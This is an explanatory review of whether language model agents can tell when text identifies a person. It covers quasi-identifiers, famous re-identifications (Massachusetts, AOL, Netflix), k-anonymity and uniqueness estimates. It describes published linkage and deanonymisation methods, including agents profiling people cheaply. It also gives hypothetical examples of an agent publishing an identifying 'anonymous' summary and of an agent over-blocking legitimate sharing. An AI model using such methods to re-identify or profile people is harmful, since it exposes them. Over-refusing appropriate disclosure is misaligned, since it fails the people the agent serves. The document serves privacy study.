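# Can language model agents judge when information identifies a person?

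## What it means for information to identify a person

Information identifies a person when someone can use it to tell that person apart from everyone else. A name is usually enough, but so are a few ordinary facts that together fit only one person, such as a job, a workplace and a recent family event. Privacy law depends on this distinction. EU rules, for example, protect personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person, but not anonymous information. AI systems that read, summarise and pass on other people's documents now also have to judge whether information identifies someone, often with nobody checking.

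Suppose a hospital with 900 staff wants to show that it takes complaints seriously. A manager tells an AI system to publish an "anonymous" summary of a recent complaint on the hospital's website. The system chooses a letter from a paediatric nurse, recently back from parental leave, whose ward has moved her to night shifts without asking her. It removes her name, staff number and phone number, and publishes the rest in two sentences. Does the summary identify her?

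The information does not identify her to a reader in another country, or at least not without some work. Even with her name deleted, it almost certainly identifies her to the people on her ward. Very few of the 900 staff, perhaps only one, are paediatric nurses just back from leave, and her colleagues know which one she is because they signed the card. A local reporter who doesn't know her might be able to identify her by searching a staff page and some public baby photographs.

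A language model agent is a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) that carries out tasks in steps using tools such as web search, files or email. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, similarly describes AI agents in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* as systems that act with some autonomy and use tools as needed to reach a goal. For example, an agent told to get a washing machine repaired might find the receipt in an inbox, look up the warranty and write to the shop.

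The agent deleted direct identifiers, which pick out a person by themselves, as a passport number does. It left in quasi-identifiers, which do not pick anyone out alone but can do so in combination. Many people share any given date of birth, for example, but probably no two of them live on the same short street. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recounts in *SP 800-188* (2023), its guidance for government agencies, that data releases in the 1990s at first left out only obvious items such as names and Social Security numbers. Researchers then worked out whose records they were by triangulating from what remained.

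To get from quasi-identifiers to a person, a reader usually needs auxiliary information, which is anything from outside the data that helps link it to someone, such as a neighbour's knowledge that there is a new pram in the hallway. Linkage is joining a record to another record or source about the same person, as when somebody matches an unsigned restaurant review of a tenth-anniversary dinner to a couple's dated photograph of the same table. Re-identification is finding out whom a record or text without direct identifiers is about, as when a parent reads in the school newsletter about a father who repairs church organs and knows who he is. Linkage can happen without re-identification. For example, in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) split individual Reddit users' histories into two profiles each and used language models to match them. A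 correct match links the two profiles but does not reveal the user's name.

### How ordinary details add up

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has a neat illustration in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Someone is watching live camera footage of a street. Many of the people on it wear black suits and many are walking dogs, so neither description picks anyone out. Only one person is doing both, and "the person in a black suit who is also walking a dog" identifies that individual. (The guidelines are a draft. As Inside Privacy reported in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the Board set 30 October as the end of the public consultation.)

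The EDPB defines identifying people as distinguishing them from others within a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require knowing their names. Nobody in the example learns a name, but a guard could still stop the dog walker at the corner.

The words "within a given context" matter because the same details can identify a person in one context but not in another. The suit and the dog that single someone out on a street would fit hundreds of people across a whole city. In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says that a birth year may single a person out within a family but not within a school class. A unique row in a table doesn't necessarily identify anyone either. The ICO shows a list of six people with six different birthday months, where every row is unique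 but nobody is identifiable. By the same reasoning, whether the nurse's letter identifies her depends on how many people at the hospital she could be, not on whether it is the only letter from a nurse in the complaints folder.

A combination of facts can identify a hospital worker who takes part in an interview study. Almutairi, Almutairi and colleagues (2026), in *Expatriate Nurses' Experiences of Psychological Safety and Cultural Adaptation*, interviewed seventeen foreign nurses at three hospitals in Riyadh. They report only the total number from each country, hospital and speciality, and did not link these details to individual participants' codes, "to reduce the risk of deductive disclosure". Only two nurses came from Egypt, and only two worked at the hospital the study calls Hospital C, so a quotation labelled with both facts might well have pointed to one person. The nurses' managers,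 who knew about the study but not who took part, would have been well placed to guess.

Social scientists use the term external confidentiality for keeping outsiders from recognising a participant, and internal confidentiality for keeping people in the same setting from recognising each other. In the work reviewed by *Ethical challenges in qualitative sociology*, researchers report trouble mainly with internal confidentiality. Insiders need very little information to recognise someone. According to *Barriers to sharing qualitative interview data and suggestions to overcome them*, it can be enough for a researcher to leave in a turn of phrase that means nothing to them. The ICO gives the example of an employee who sees an absence statistic and realises that it concerns a colleague on long-term sick leave.

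### Sensitivity, inference and appropriateness

Identification is easily confused with other privacy questions, such as sensitivity, which is how much harm a fact can do. "The hospital chaplain won the staff chess tournament" identifies the chaplain, if there is only one, but harms nobody. A national count of syphilis cases is about a very sensitive subject but identifies no one. An agent that reacts to words like "complaint" or "illness" might withhold the nurse's summary for the wrong reason, then release a cheerful paragraph in which a job title, a village and a vintage car together identify someone.

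Attribute inference means working out a fact about someone, such as an illness, without necessarily learning who they are. It is easiest to distinguish from re-identification when the person's identity is already known. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had agents answer intrusive questions about the family, relationships and location of consenting volunteers, using only sources that anyone can query online. The agents matched professional investigators at one eighteenth of the cost. One dossier gave a man's street and house number, which the agent had decoded from the letters and digits of his email domain. The agents re-identified nobody, because each volunteer's identity was known from the start. The finding still matters indirectly for the nurse, because anyone who wonders which nurse wrote the letter can now cheaply gather such facts as auxiliary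 information. Volunteers estimated that compiling a dossier would take a person a median of 30 hours.

Part of the confusion arises because clues to an attribute add up in the same way as clues to a person. In one case from *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), a test for software that screens outgoing messages, a traveller asks an accommodation provider for a fridge that stays cold, a juice box by the bed and a list of carbohydrate grams. No single request reveals diabetes, but together they do. To ensure this, the researchers scored clues by how far each moved a checking model from chance towards certainty about the attribute, and kept a group only if every clue alone moved it less than 45% of the way and the whole group moved it at least 50%. They call the clues quasi-identifiers, using the term more broadly than usual, since the clues point to an illness and the provider presumably knows who is asking.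 A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model would detect the problem with the nurse's summary.

Attribute inference can also be a step towards re-identification. Lermen and colleagues describe deanonymisation as profiling an anonymous person from their posts, then matching the profile to a known identity. A model may be good at profiling but poor at matching.

The distinction is less clear in law than in computer science. The EDPB imagines a staff survey in which a line manager sees only how many people chose each score. If the whole team answered and nobody gave more than 3 out of 5, the manager knows that every member is critical of the company culture, without matching any answer to a person. The EDPB holds that these totals relate to each team member individually. By contrast, the statement "Green is a popular colour" remains anonymous even if a reader concludes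 from it that Connor likes green, because that conclusion rests on the general population and not on anything Connor said.

Appropriateness depends on whether sharing suits the setting. The same traveller may want a clinic that is arranging care to know about the diabetes, but not want the accommodation provider to know. The traveller may be equally identifiable to both, since both may have the traveller's name on file. In the hospital, the agent would be right to send the nurse's full letter, including her name, to the officer who investigates complaints. An agent that blocked the letter on privacy grounds would be failing her, even though the letter identifies her completely.

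### The two errors

An agent can treat identifying information as anonymous, or anonymous information as identifying. The first error, missed identification, first harms the person concerned, as when the nurse's manager reads the website, recognises her and makes her working life worse. It is also very hard to undo. The ICO calls it almost impossible to retract data after a public release. NIST adds that an agency has to plan for related datasets that it or others may release later, so a summary that is safe this year may identify someone in the future.

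A false alarm is treating information as identifying when it isn't. If twenty paediatric nurses had come back from leave that spring, the published summary would have been fairly harmless. An agent that reduced it to "a member of staff raised a concern about working patterns" would then have removed the only finding worth publishing, that nurses returning from leave are ending up on night shifts. NIST describes the same trade-off for statistics, where more aggressive de-identification generally makes the data less accurate.

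(The plain names are safer than the statistical ones. The EDPB uses "false positive" for wrongly concluding that data is anonymous, whereas engineers testing a tool that flags identifying text would count that very mistake as a false negative.)

Missing an identification is usually worse than raising a false alarm, because an agent can still publish later what it held back. This is a reason for some caution, and the EDPB lets organisations use a simplified assessment that accepts more false alarms in return for fewer misses. But an agent that called everything identifying, though it would never miss a case, would be useless for the work and would not be applying the legal standard. The ICO tells organisations to disregard purely hypothetical chances of identification, and it does not count even a correct guess as a disclosure if the guesser had no real certainty. Any test of a model therefore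 has to count both misses and false alarms.

### What the judgement takes

Many experiments measure whether language models can find people. The agent at the hospital instead has to judge, before it publishes something, whether someone else could use it to find a person. This takes several abilities, and a model might have only some of them, so the sections below cover each in turn.

The agent has to notice details that could help identify someone. "Recently back from parental leave" looks like background, and a filter that looks for names and numbers will let it through. The agent then has to estimate the size of the matching group, meaning all the people who fit the details. For this it needs a rough idea of how many paediatric nurses a hospital of 900 employs and how many of them return from leave in any few months. It also needs to know what other people can find out. Much of that information,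 such as the staff page, baby photographs and talk on the ward, is not in its files.

The legal standard depends on whose viewpoint is relevant. The hospital holds the original letter and can always tell who wrote it, but for a page on a public website, the relevant people include everyone who may read it, including colleagues of the letter's writer.

Finally, the agent has to do all this unprompted. The manager asked for a summary and assumed that leaving out the name would make it anonymous. A model that answers correctly when a researcher asks "could this text identify anyone?" has shown that it can make the judgement, but the hospital's agent has to raise the question itself while working on a web page.

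## How the Massachusetts, AOL and Netflix data were re-identified

People debating whether "anonymous" data is really anonymous often cite three releases: hospital records of Massachusetts state employees in the 1990s, search queries from AOL in 2006, and film ratings from Netflix in the same year. Each organisation removed the names before releasing the data. Outsiders still matched records to people, though some matches are much more certain than others.

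### Massachusetts: a birth date, a sex and a postcode

The Group Insurance Commission, which arranges health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, gave researchers data on its members' hospital visits. It had deleted names and addresses but left in each patient's date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code (the US postcode), along with diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. William Weld, then the state's governor, assured the public that the deletions protected patients.

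Latanya Sweeney, a graduate student at MIT, looked for Weld's own record in the hospital data. Weld lived in Cambridge, and Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, describes buying the city's voter list for twenty dollars. The list gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. The hospital data also included ZIP code, birth date and sex, so anyone with both tables could match names to diagnoses. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, quotes the best-known account of the result, by the law professor Paul Ohm. According to Ohm, six people in Cambridge shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of the three lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney sent the governor's health records to his office.

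None of the three facts is unusual on its own, but they can be combined in many ways. Sweeney counted two sexes, five ZIP codes and 365 birthdays in each of 100 years, which makes 365,000 combinations for fewer than 55,000 voters. Most combinations therefore match no voter, and many of the rest match only one.

She then estimated that 87% of Americans, or 216 million of the 248 million people in the 1990 census, are unique in this way. The census tables don't give birth dates, so she worked from the number of people in each age band in each ZIP code. Between the ages of 19 and 24, for example, there are 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 possible pairs of birth date and sex. She counted all the residents of that age in a ZIP code as unique if there were no more than 4,380 of them, and none if there were more.

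This rule overcounts the unique people in small groups. If 4,000 people fall at random into 4,380 slots, many share a slot and only about 40% end up alone. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) instead uses the expected number of people who are alone. If n people share a sex, a ZIP code and a year of birth, the expected number whose birthday no one else in the group shares is n × (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. For 100 men, that gives 76.

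Golle's total was 63% of the population in 2000 and 61% in 1990, so the ten-year difference doesn't explain the gap with Sweeney's figure. Golle had too little detail about Sweeney's methods to explain the gap, but guessed that the coarse age tables in the 1990 census might be partly responsible. The counting rule probably matters more. Sweeney later described her figure as a ceiling, writing in *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* that "at most 87 percent" had unique combinations.

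Golle's figure is the better one to use, and by that figure most people in the country are still unique. But it depends heavily on knowing the exact day of birth. With only the month and year, the share of people who are unique falls to 4.2%, and with only the year, to 0.2%.

### Was the governor a special case?

Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, thinks that Weld could be re-identified mainly because he was famous. On 18 May 1996, Weld collapsed on stage at a college graduation. Local television showed the footage repeatedly, and newspapers reported which hospital he went to, what tests he had, and that he left the next day with a diagnosis of influenza. Anyone who had followed the news could have picked out his record from the dates and the diagnosis, without a voter list. An intruder looking for an ordinary resident of Cambridge would not have known whether that person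 was in the data.

Barth-Jones also objects that the voter list covered only 55% of Cambridge's roughly 99,000 residents, so a man who wasn't on it might have shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code. He estimates a 62% chance that Weld was the only fifty-year-old man in that ZIP code with his birthday, based on a later census count of 174 men of that age there.

That figure seems too low because it is the chance that none of the other 173 men shared Weld's birthday, and Sweeney could already rule out every other man on the list. Barth-Jones estimates that about 35% of the city's adults were missing from the list. If the same share of these men was missing, Sweeney could not rule out about 60 of them, and the chance that Weld was the only man with his birthday rises to roughly 85%.

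Ann Cavoukian and Daniel Castro repeated the objection about the incomplete list in a 2014 report defending de-identification, and the computer scientists Narayanan and Felten (2014) replied to them in *No silver bullet*. They point out that Sweeney didn't need a complete list of residents because she was looking for one man. She needed his birth date, sex and ZIP code, which the list had right and which she could have found elsewhere. (They note that it would take a minute to find all three on Wikipedia for Deval Patrick, who was governor when they wrote.) People who don't vote are therefore at risk too. If two patients share all three details, someone who knows that the person they are looking for has, say, a visible skin condition may still be able to pick out the right medical record.

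The two sides have different searches in mind. Someone who starts with a record and wants to know whose it is has to be sure that nobody else fits, and an incomplete list makes that hard. It is easier to start with a person and look for their record. If the searcher knows that the person is in the data and only one record fits, it doesn't matter who else lives in Cambridge. Colleagues, neighbours and former spouses nearly always start with the person.

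Sweeney's Washington study suggests that people don't have to be famous to be re-identified, and that a paragraph in a local newspaper can be enough. The state sold a file of 648,384 hospital stays in 2011 for $50, with no names and no full birth dates. She searched that year's newspapers for people who had gone to hospital, most of them after a road crash or an assault, and compared their age, home town, hospital and type of injury with the file. Of 81 people, 35 matched exactly one record. A reporter then confirmed matches by contacting patients. Few of these people were public figures.

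Sweeney's lab also answered the complaint that nobody had shown the original three details could identify other people. It linked profiles in the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers publish their genetic and health data, to voter lists and other public information. According to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, 84–97% of the names the lab proposed were correct. These figures exclude profiles the lab could not name.

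### AOL: one woman's searches

In August 2006 AOL, then a large American internet company, posted about 20 million search queries online for academics to study. Some 650,000 of its customers had typed them over three months. AOL had replaced each user name with a number, which was the same on all of that person's queries, but hadn't changed the queries themselves.

In *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, the New York Times reporters Barbaro and Zeller (2006) traced one of those numbers to a person. Some of the user's searches, such as "numb fingers", "60 single men" and "dog that urinates on everything", could have come from almost anybody. But she had also searched for "landscapers in Lilburn, Ga", homes sold in a particular housing development in the same county, and several people with the surname Arnold. These searches, along with phone listings, led the reporters to Thelma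 Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn with three dogs. When a reporter read her some of the searches, she said, "Those are my searches," which confirmed the match without any need to estimate the size of a population.

AOL apologised, but the digital-rights group EFF pointed out that it also played down the release by saying that no personally identifiable data was linked to the accounts. AOL conceded that queries could sometimes contain such information, and *Privacy breach spurs AOL shake-up* (Jesdanun, 2006) reported that some included Social Security numbers.

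A simple filter can find a Social Security number, but it would have had more trouble finding the searches that identified Arnold. It might have deleted every surname and town, which would have made the data much less useful to researchers, but it could not have told which places mattered. Arnold also asked about the best season to visit Italy, where she doesn't live. Standard lists of identifiers don't include landscapers, yet a search for "landscapers in Lilburn" suggests that the searcher lives there, because people usually hire landscapers for their own gardens. Similarly, several searches for people named Arnold suggest that the searcher shares the surname, because people look up their relatives.

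The reporters identified the right woman, but her searches were misleading about her health. She had looked up hand tremors, dry mouth and bipolar disorder, and a reader could easily have concluded that she was ill, but she routinely looked up medical conditions for worried friends. Someone who re-identifies a person correctly can still infer the wrong things about them.

Nobody knows how many of the other users someone could have identified. AOL's spokesman had heard of no other cases at the time, though several bloggers claimed to have identified people. The reporters needed only one person for their story, so their single success can't be used to estimate a success rate. AOL took the file down within days, but other people had already copied it. AOL's technology chief left, and the company fired two other employees.

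### Netflix: a few films and some rough dates

Two months later Netflix, which then rented out DVDs, launched a million-dollar contest to improve its film recommendations. It released about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, roughly an eighth of its customers, to the contestants. Each rating consisted of a film, a score from one to five and a date. Netflix had removed everything else about the subscribers. It told the public that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data, because it was a small sample and Netflix had altered some of it.

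In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) test this by asking acquaintances for their Netflix rating histories. They found two of those people's records in the data. At most 1 of 306 ratings had changed in one record, and at most 5 of 229 in the other.

Their main attack needs much less than a full viewing history. Suppose a colleague mentions that she loved one obscure documentary, hated another and saw both around the middle of March. The algorithm scores every record in the data against these facts. A record gets points for each film she mentioned that it contains, and more points if the rating and date are close to what the attacker remembers.

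Films with few ratings count for more. A film rated by n subscribers has a weight of 1/log(n), so a film with 100 ratings weighs two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. Many people have seen any given blockbuster, so knowing that the colleague saw it barely narrows the search.

The algorithm adds up the points, which is what allows it to tolerate errors. If the attacker has misremembered a film, the right record misses some points but can still win on the others. (Narayanan and Shmatikov also describe a simpler version, useful for proofs, that judges each record by its worst-fitting film. There, a single false memory could rule out the right person.)

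Some record will always score highest, so the highest score alone isn't enough for a match. The algorithm divides the gap between the best and second-best scores by the standard deviation of all the scores, which measures their spread, and reports no match if the result is below 1.5. Netflix had published the records of only an eighth of its customers, so the colleague might well not be in the data. Without this check, the attacker would then get the stranger whose tastes were most like hers. To test the check, Narayanan and Shmatikov ran the algorithm on a record, deleted that record and ran it again. With high probability, it found the record the first time and reported no match the second time.

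They then measured how much an attacker has to know, by taking facts from the released records and blurring them.

| What the attacker knows | Share of records singled out |
|---|---|
| 8 ratings, 2 of which may be wrong, with dates up to 14 days out | 99% |
| 2 ratings, with dates up to 3 days out | 68% |
| 8 films outside the 500 most rated, 2 of which may be wrong, with no dates | 84% |

So little information is enough to identify someone because people's film histories hardly overlap. The average subscriber in the data had rated 213 films, and for most subscribers, nobody else had rated even a roughly similar set. Also, 80% of subscribers had rated at least ten films outside the top 500.

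These percentages come from a simulation in which the attacker took its facts from the same data it was searching, and nobody learned anyone's name. To try the attack on real people, Narayanan and Shmatikov used public ratings on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where many users post under their own names. The site's terms limited them to a few dozen users, and they found two matches. The best-matching Netflix record scored 28 standard deviations above the second-best for one user and 15 for the other. For nearly all the remaining users, the gap was no more than 2.

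Chance is a very poor explanation for gaps that size. Still, nobody confirmed either match, whereas Thelma Arnold confirmed hers. The researchers had no access to Netflix's customer list and described the IMDb result as a proof of concept. They also guessed at one matched subscriber's politics and religion from his ratings of films such as *Fahrenheit 9/11* and *Jesus of Nazareth*. Those guesses are much weaker than the match itself, for the same reason that Arnold's searches were a poor guide to her health.

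Cavoukian and Castro divided the two matches by all 480,189 subscribers and got a risk of 0.0004%. Narayanan, one of the researchers who made the matches, and Felten compare this to watching a video of someone breaking a car's security system and concluding that only one car in a million is at risk. The researchers had tried to match a few dozen people, most of whom were probably not in the released sample. The two matches show that the attack can work outside a simulation, but not how often it does.

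### Were these just badly prepared data?

A common defence of de-identification is that nobody had properly prepared the data in the famous cases. The main evidence comes from El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*. They looked for attacks that had re-identified people, leaving out simulations and estimates of risk, and found fourteen, including the three described here. The attackers re-identified an average of 26% of records (95% confidence interval 5% to 48%), and an average of 34% in the six attacks on health data (0% to 74%). Many of the studies were small and they differed greatly from one another, so neither average is much use for estimating the risk to a particular dataset.

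More importantly, they found that twelve of the fourteen attacks were on data that did not meet an existing standard for de-identification. By this they mostly meant Safe Harbor, a rule under US health privacy law that lists eighteen kinds of detail to remove or make coarser, including full birth dates and five-digit ZIP codes. In the only attack on health data that met the standard, researchers correctly re-identified 2 of 15,000 records, or 0.013%.

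This is fairly good evidence that coarser dates and places protect a simple table against someone with a public register, and it fits the steep fall in Golle's percentages. It is less reassuring about other data. Safe Harbor took effect in 2003 and was partly inspired by Weld's case, so it isn't surprising that the rule blocks Sweeney's method. The review also says that the Netflix data would have failed Safe Harbor because it contained dates. Deleting the dates would not have solved the problem, because in Narayanan and Shmatikov's simulation an attacker who knew no dates could still single out 84% of subscribers from a few less popular films.

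El Emam and colleagues also acknowledge that some attacks may be unpublished, because failed attacks make uninteresting papers and people with bad motives don't write papers. They repeat an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find customers in a cancer registry. By their calculation, 23 unpublished attacks with a 10% success rate would lower the average significantly. The review did not at first disclose that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a company that sells de-identification. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) added this four years later. The omission doesn't make the findings wrong, but readers should have been told from the start.

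Narayanan and Felten go further and argue that nobody can meaningfully quantify the risk of re-identification. Their example is a set of insurance claims that El Emam's team prepared for another public contest, the Heritage Health Prize. The team estimated the probability of re-identifying a patient at 0.84%, assuming among other things that an attacker doesn't know the order of events, such as whether a heart attack came before a broken arm. The organisers asked Narayanan to attack the data. He assumed instead that the attacker knows the year of each visit, and his estimate was up to 12.5%.

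He also thought that El Emam's team had done the best job anyone could, and he found no large public database that would make the attack practical at the time. So the disagreement is mostly about what to assume an attacker knows. Narayanan and Felten call such estimates "fundamentally meaningless", which seems too strong, because an estimate that states its assumptions can still help to compare two ways of preparing the same table. But a patient learns very little about her own risk from a figure of 1% with no stated assumptions if her brother-in-law knows when she was in hospital.

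There is the least evidence for ordinary writing. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (2025) still relies on El Emam's review, and notes that none of the six attacks on health data in that review involved clinical text. The nurse's letter in the hospital example is more like Arnold's searches than Sweeney's table.

### Judging these releases in advance

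Before releasing the Massachusetts records, someone at the Insurance Commission could have seen the main problem, without knowing anything about any patient, by roughly dividing a city's population by the number of possible combinations of birth date, sex and ZIP code. To foresee that the governor could be identified, they would also have had to know that Cambridge sold its voter list for twenty dollars and remember that his hospital stay had been on television.

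The arithmetic would not have helped at AOL, because the data had no column for home town or surname. A query about landscapers or about a person named Arnold is harmless on its own, so someone would have had to read each customer's queries together and ask why the customer typed them, which nobody could have done for all 20 million queries.

The Netflix data is the hardest of the three to judge by looking at it. No film identifies a subscriber by itself, and whether a rating helps an attacker depends on whether the subscriber happened to mention it to someone, such as a colleague. A reviewer would have had to assume that an attacker might know any few of the ratings in a record, and then compare the record with all the others to see whether a few are enough to single it out. An agent that sees only one customer's ratings can't make that comparison, so it would have to know already that two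 people almost never have the same list of 200 films.

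## Quasi-identifiers and the number of people who match

Tore Dalenius seems to have introduced the term "quasi-identifier" in a 1986 paper on finding people in anonymous census records. According to Bettini, Wang and Jajodia in *The Role of Quasi-identifiers in k-Anonymity Revisited* (2006), he meant a set of values that could re-identify one person or a group of people. He included groups because their members might collude. If three people fit the same three records, any two of them can share what they know and work out which record belongs to the third.

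In 1998, after Sweeney had found Governor Weld's hospital record, she and Samarati defined a quasi-identifier in *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information* as a set of details that someone can use to link a record to an outside source, such as a voter list. They wanted every combination of these details in a published table to fit at least k people. No publisher can look up everyone in the outside world, so they proposed a test of the table alone, called k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k records.

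In symbols, let T be the table, Q its quasi-identifier columns and r[Q] the values that record r has in those columns. Then every record r in T must satisfy |{s in T : s[Q] = r[Q]}| ≥ k, where the bars denote the number of records. If each person has only one record, k matching records mean that at least k people have those details. The method works only if the publisher chose the right columns for Q.

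### A table with six records

Suppose a clinic wants to publish these records, and treats postcode, birth year and sex as quasi-identifiers:

| Record | Postcode | Birth year | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4021 | 1984 | female | asthma |
| 2 | 4021 | 1984 | female | migraine |
| 3 | 4023 | 1987 | female | diabetes |
| 4 | 4057 | 1962 | male | hepatitis C |
| 5 | 4057 | 1965 | male | hepatitis C |
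| 6 | 4058 | 1968 | male | hepatitis C |

Records 1 and 2 match each other, but the other four are unique, so k is 1. Samarati and Sweeney's main remedy is generalisation, which means replacing values with broader ones. Hiding the last digit of the postcode isn't enough here, because records 3 to 6 still have birth years of their own. Replacing birth years with decades isn't enough either, because records 3 and 6 still have postcodes of their own. If the clinic does both, k rises to 3:

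| Records | Postcode | Born | Sex | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 402* | 1980s | female | asthma, migraine, diabetes |
| 4–6 | 405* | 1960s | male | hepatitis C (all three) |

Now suppose a woman knows that her neighbour, a man born in 1965 who lives in postcode 4057, is a patient at the clinic. She can't tell which of the last three records is his, but all three have the same diagnosis, so she learns his anyway. The table allows attribute inference even though it prevents re-identification.

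Later researchers added conditions to deal with this. l-diversity requires every group to contain at least l well-represented values of the sensitive column. The women's group has three different diagnoses, but the men's group has only one and would fail for any l above 1. A group whose diagnoses are hepatitis C, cirrhosis and liver cancer can pass and still reveal that everyone in it has a serious liver disease. t-closeness therefore requires the mix of diagnoses in each group to differ from the mix in the whole table by at most t.

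### Unique in the data or unique in the population

Records 3 to 6 were each unique among the six records, but we can't infer from this how many people in those postcodes match them. The difference between being unique in the data and being unique in the population matters most when a publisher releases only a sample.

Suppose a hospital chain publishes a random 1% of its patient records, and one of them has details that fit 30 of its patients. Each of the other 29 has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all of them are left out is 0.99²⁹, or about 75%. The record will therefore probably look unique. But someone who picks one of the 30 patients at random and says that the record is theirs has only a 3% chance of being right. The reverse can't happen, because a record that is unique in the population is also unique in any sample that contains it. (Someone who already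 knows that a particular patient is in the sample needs only the sample to be unique, for the same reason that Sweeney didn't need a complete list of voters.)

*Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes k-map, a variant of k-anonymity that counts matches in the larger population instead of in the released table. Bettini and colleagues similarly argue that k-anonymity only makes sense relative to the outside world. They point out that if the census shows that at least 500 people share each combination of postcode and sex, then any table with only those two columns is safe for every k up to 500, even if the table has a single row.

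A single letter is always unique among the documents an agent is about to publish, just as a single row is unique in its dataset, so only the number of matching people in the population is useful. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* gives rough counts for the Pittsburgh metropolitan area. About 865,000 people there are aged 20 to 49, and 423,000 of them are women. Narrowing the age to 25–29 leaves 70,000 women, of whom 6,500 are Black. A small study could easily have only one Black woman aged 25–29, even though thousands of others live in the area.

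### Estimating the population from a sample

When someone finds a match in a sample, the publisher can reply that it might be a coincidence. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, imagine a health insurer that publishes 1,000 of its 100,000 customer records. An employer knows that John Doe is a man from Berkeley with breast cancer, knows his birth date, and finds exactly one matching record. The insurer replies that the record could belong to any of the 99,000 customers it left out.

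Rocher and colleagues show how to estimate whether a combination of details belongs to only one person. If each member of a population of n people has the combination with probability p, the chance that someone who has it is the only one is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. They also calculate the chance that a match is correct, which is (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/(np). This is higher than the chance of being unique, because someone who guesses between two candidates is still right half the time.

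Estimating p by counting matches in the sample doesn't work, because with many columns nearly every combination of values occurs once or not at all. The researchers instead work out how common each value is in its own column, such as each age or marital status, and how strongly each pair of columns is related. Age and marital status are related, for example, because few twenty-year-olds are widowed. A Gaussian copula, a standard way to join separate distributions using their correlations, combines these measurements into an estimate of p for any combination, including those that the sample doesn't contain. Fifteen columns have only 105 pairs, so a fairly small sample can be enough.

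They tested this on 210 populations for which they had complete data, so they knew who was unique. Using 1% samples, they estimated the share of unique people with an average error of about 4 percentage points. They also predicted whether each individual was unique. Of the records that the model gave more than a 95% chance of being unique, an average of 6.7% were not, so the model was slightly overconfident.

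For Weld, they estimate a 58% chance that he was unique and a 77% chance that Sweeney had the right record. The first figure is close to Barth-Jones's 62%, and neither estimate uses the voter list to rule anyone out. If the hospital data had also included Weld's number of children (five), the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

One study found that 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be unique given fifteen demographic details. Its abstract applies this figure to "Americans", but if none of the fifteen details is a location, the larger US population would contain more possible matches.

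The result is a good answer to the insurer because it shows that leaving most people out of a detailed dataset doesn't make a match doubtful. It is less informative about how often re-identification happens, because the figure assumes that the searcher correctly knows all fifteen details. An employer who knows only three is in much the same position as Sweeney was with Weld.

A popular shortcut for such estimates is to count bits of information, where one bit halves the number of people who fit. Thirty-three bits should then be enough to identify anyone on Earth, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, explain that this assumes every combination of details is equally common, which is rarely true. In their model, details that carry 40 bits on average can correctly match anywhere from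 45% to 99% of the world's people, depending on how unevenly people are spread over the combinations. Multiplying a few rough fractions together, as an agent might do for the nurse's letter, can go wrong for the same reason. (Whether language models can estimate k from ordinary writing is a question for a later section.)

### Why nobody can write a complete list

To use k-anonymity, someone has to decide which columns are quasi-identifiers. No fixed list of quasi-identifiers can be complete, because whether a detail helps to identify someone depends on what other people know, and that varies from person to person and grows over time. The same detail can be a quasi-identifier in one setting and not in another, so an agent that only checks documents against a list can miss some.

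Samarati and Sweeney assume that the publisher has chosen the right columns as quasi-identifiers, but they acknowledge that the publisher can't foresee every link because there are too many semi-public and private sources, such as pharmacy records and membership lists. They point to policies, laws and contracts as ways to address the remaining risk.

#### Does it depend on what others know?

Location data is good evidence that a few quasi-identifiers can single out a person. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of mobile phone data from 1.5 million people, which gave each person's location by the hour, to the nearest phone antenna. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of people. Making the data coarser helped little. Uniqueness fell with roughly the tenth root of the resolution, so making the data ten times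 coarser lowers it by only about a fifth.

Whether one of these points is a quasi-identifier depends on what the person looking at the data already knows. Thousands of phones may be near the main station at nine on a Tuesday morning, and knowing that one of them was there is useless to anyone who doesn't know whose it was. But to a colleague who shared the owner's train, it is one of the four points needed. A list of quasi-identifiers would therefore have to include every place and every hour.

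The share was lower than 95% in Shenzhen, where *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people and that further points raised this to no more than about 80%. Like the simulated attack on the Netflix data, these studies count records singled out, not people named.

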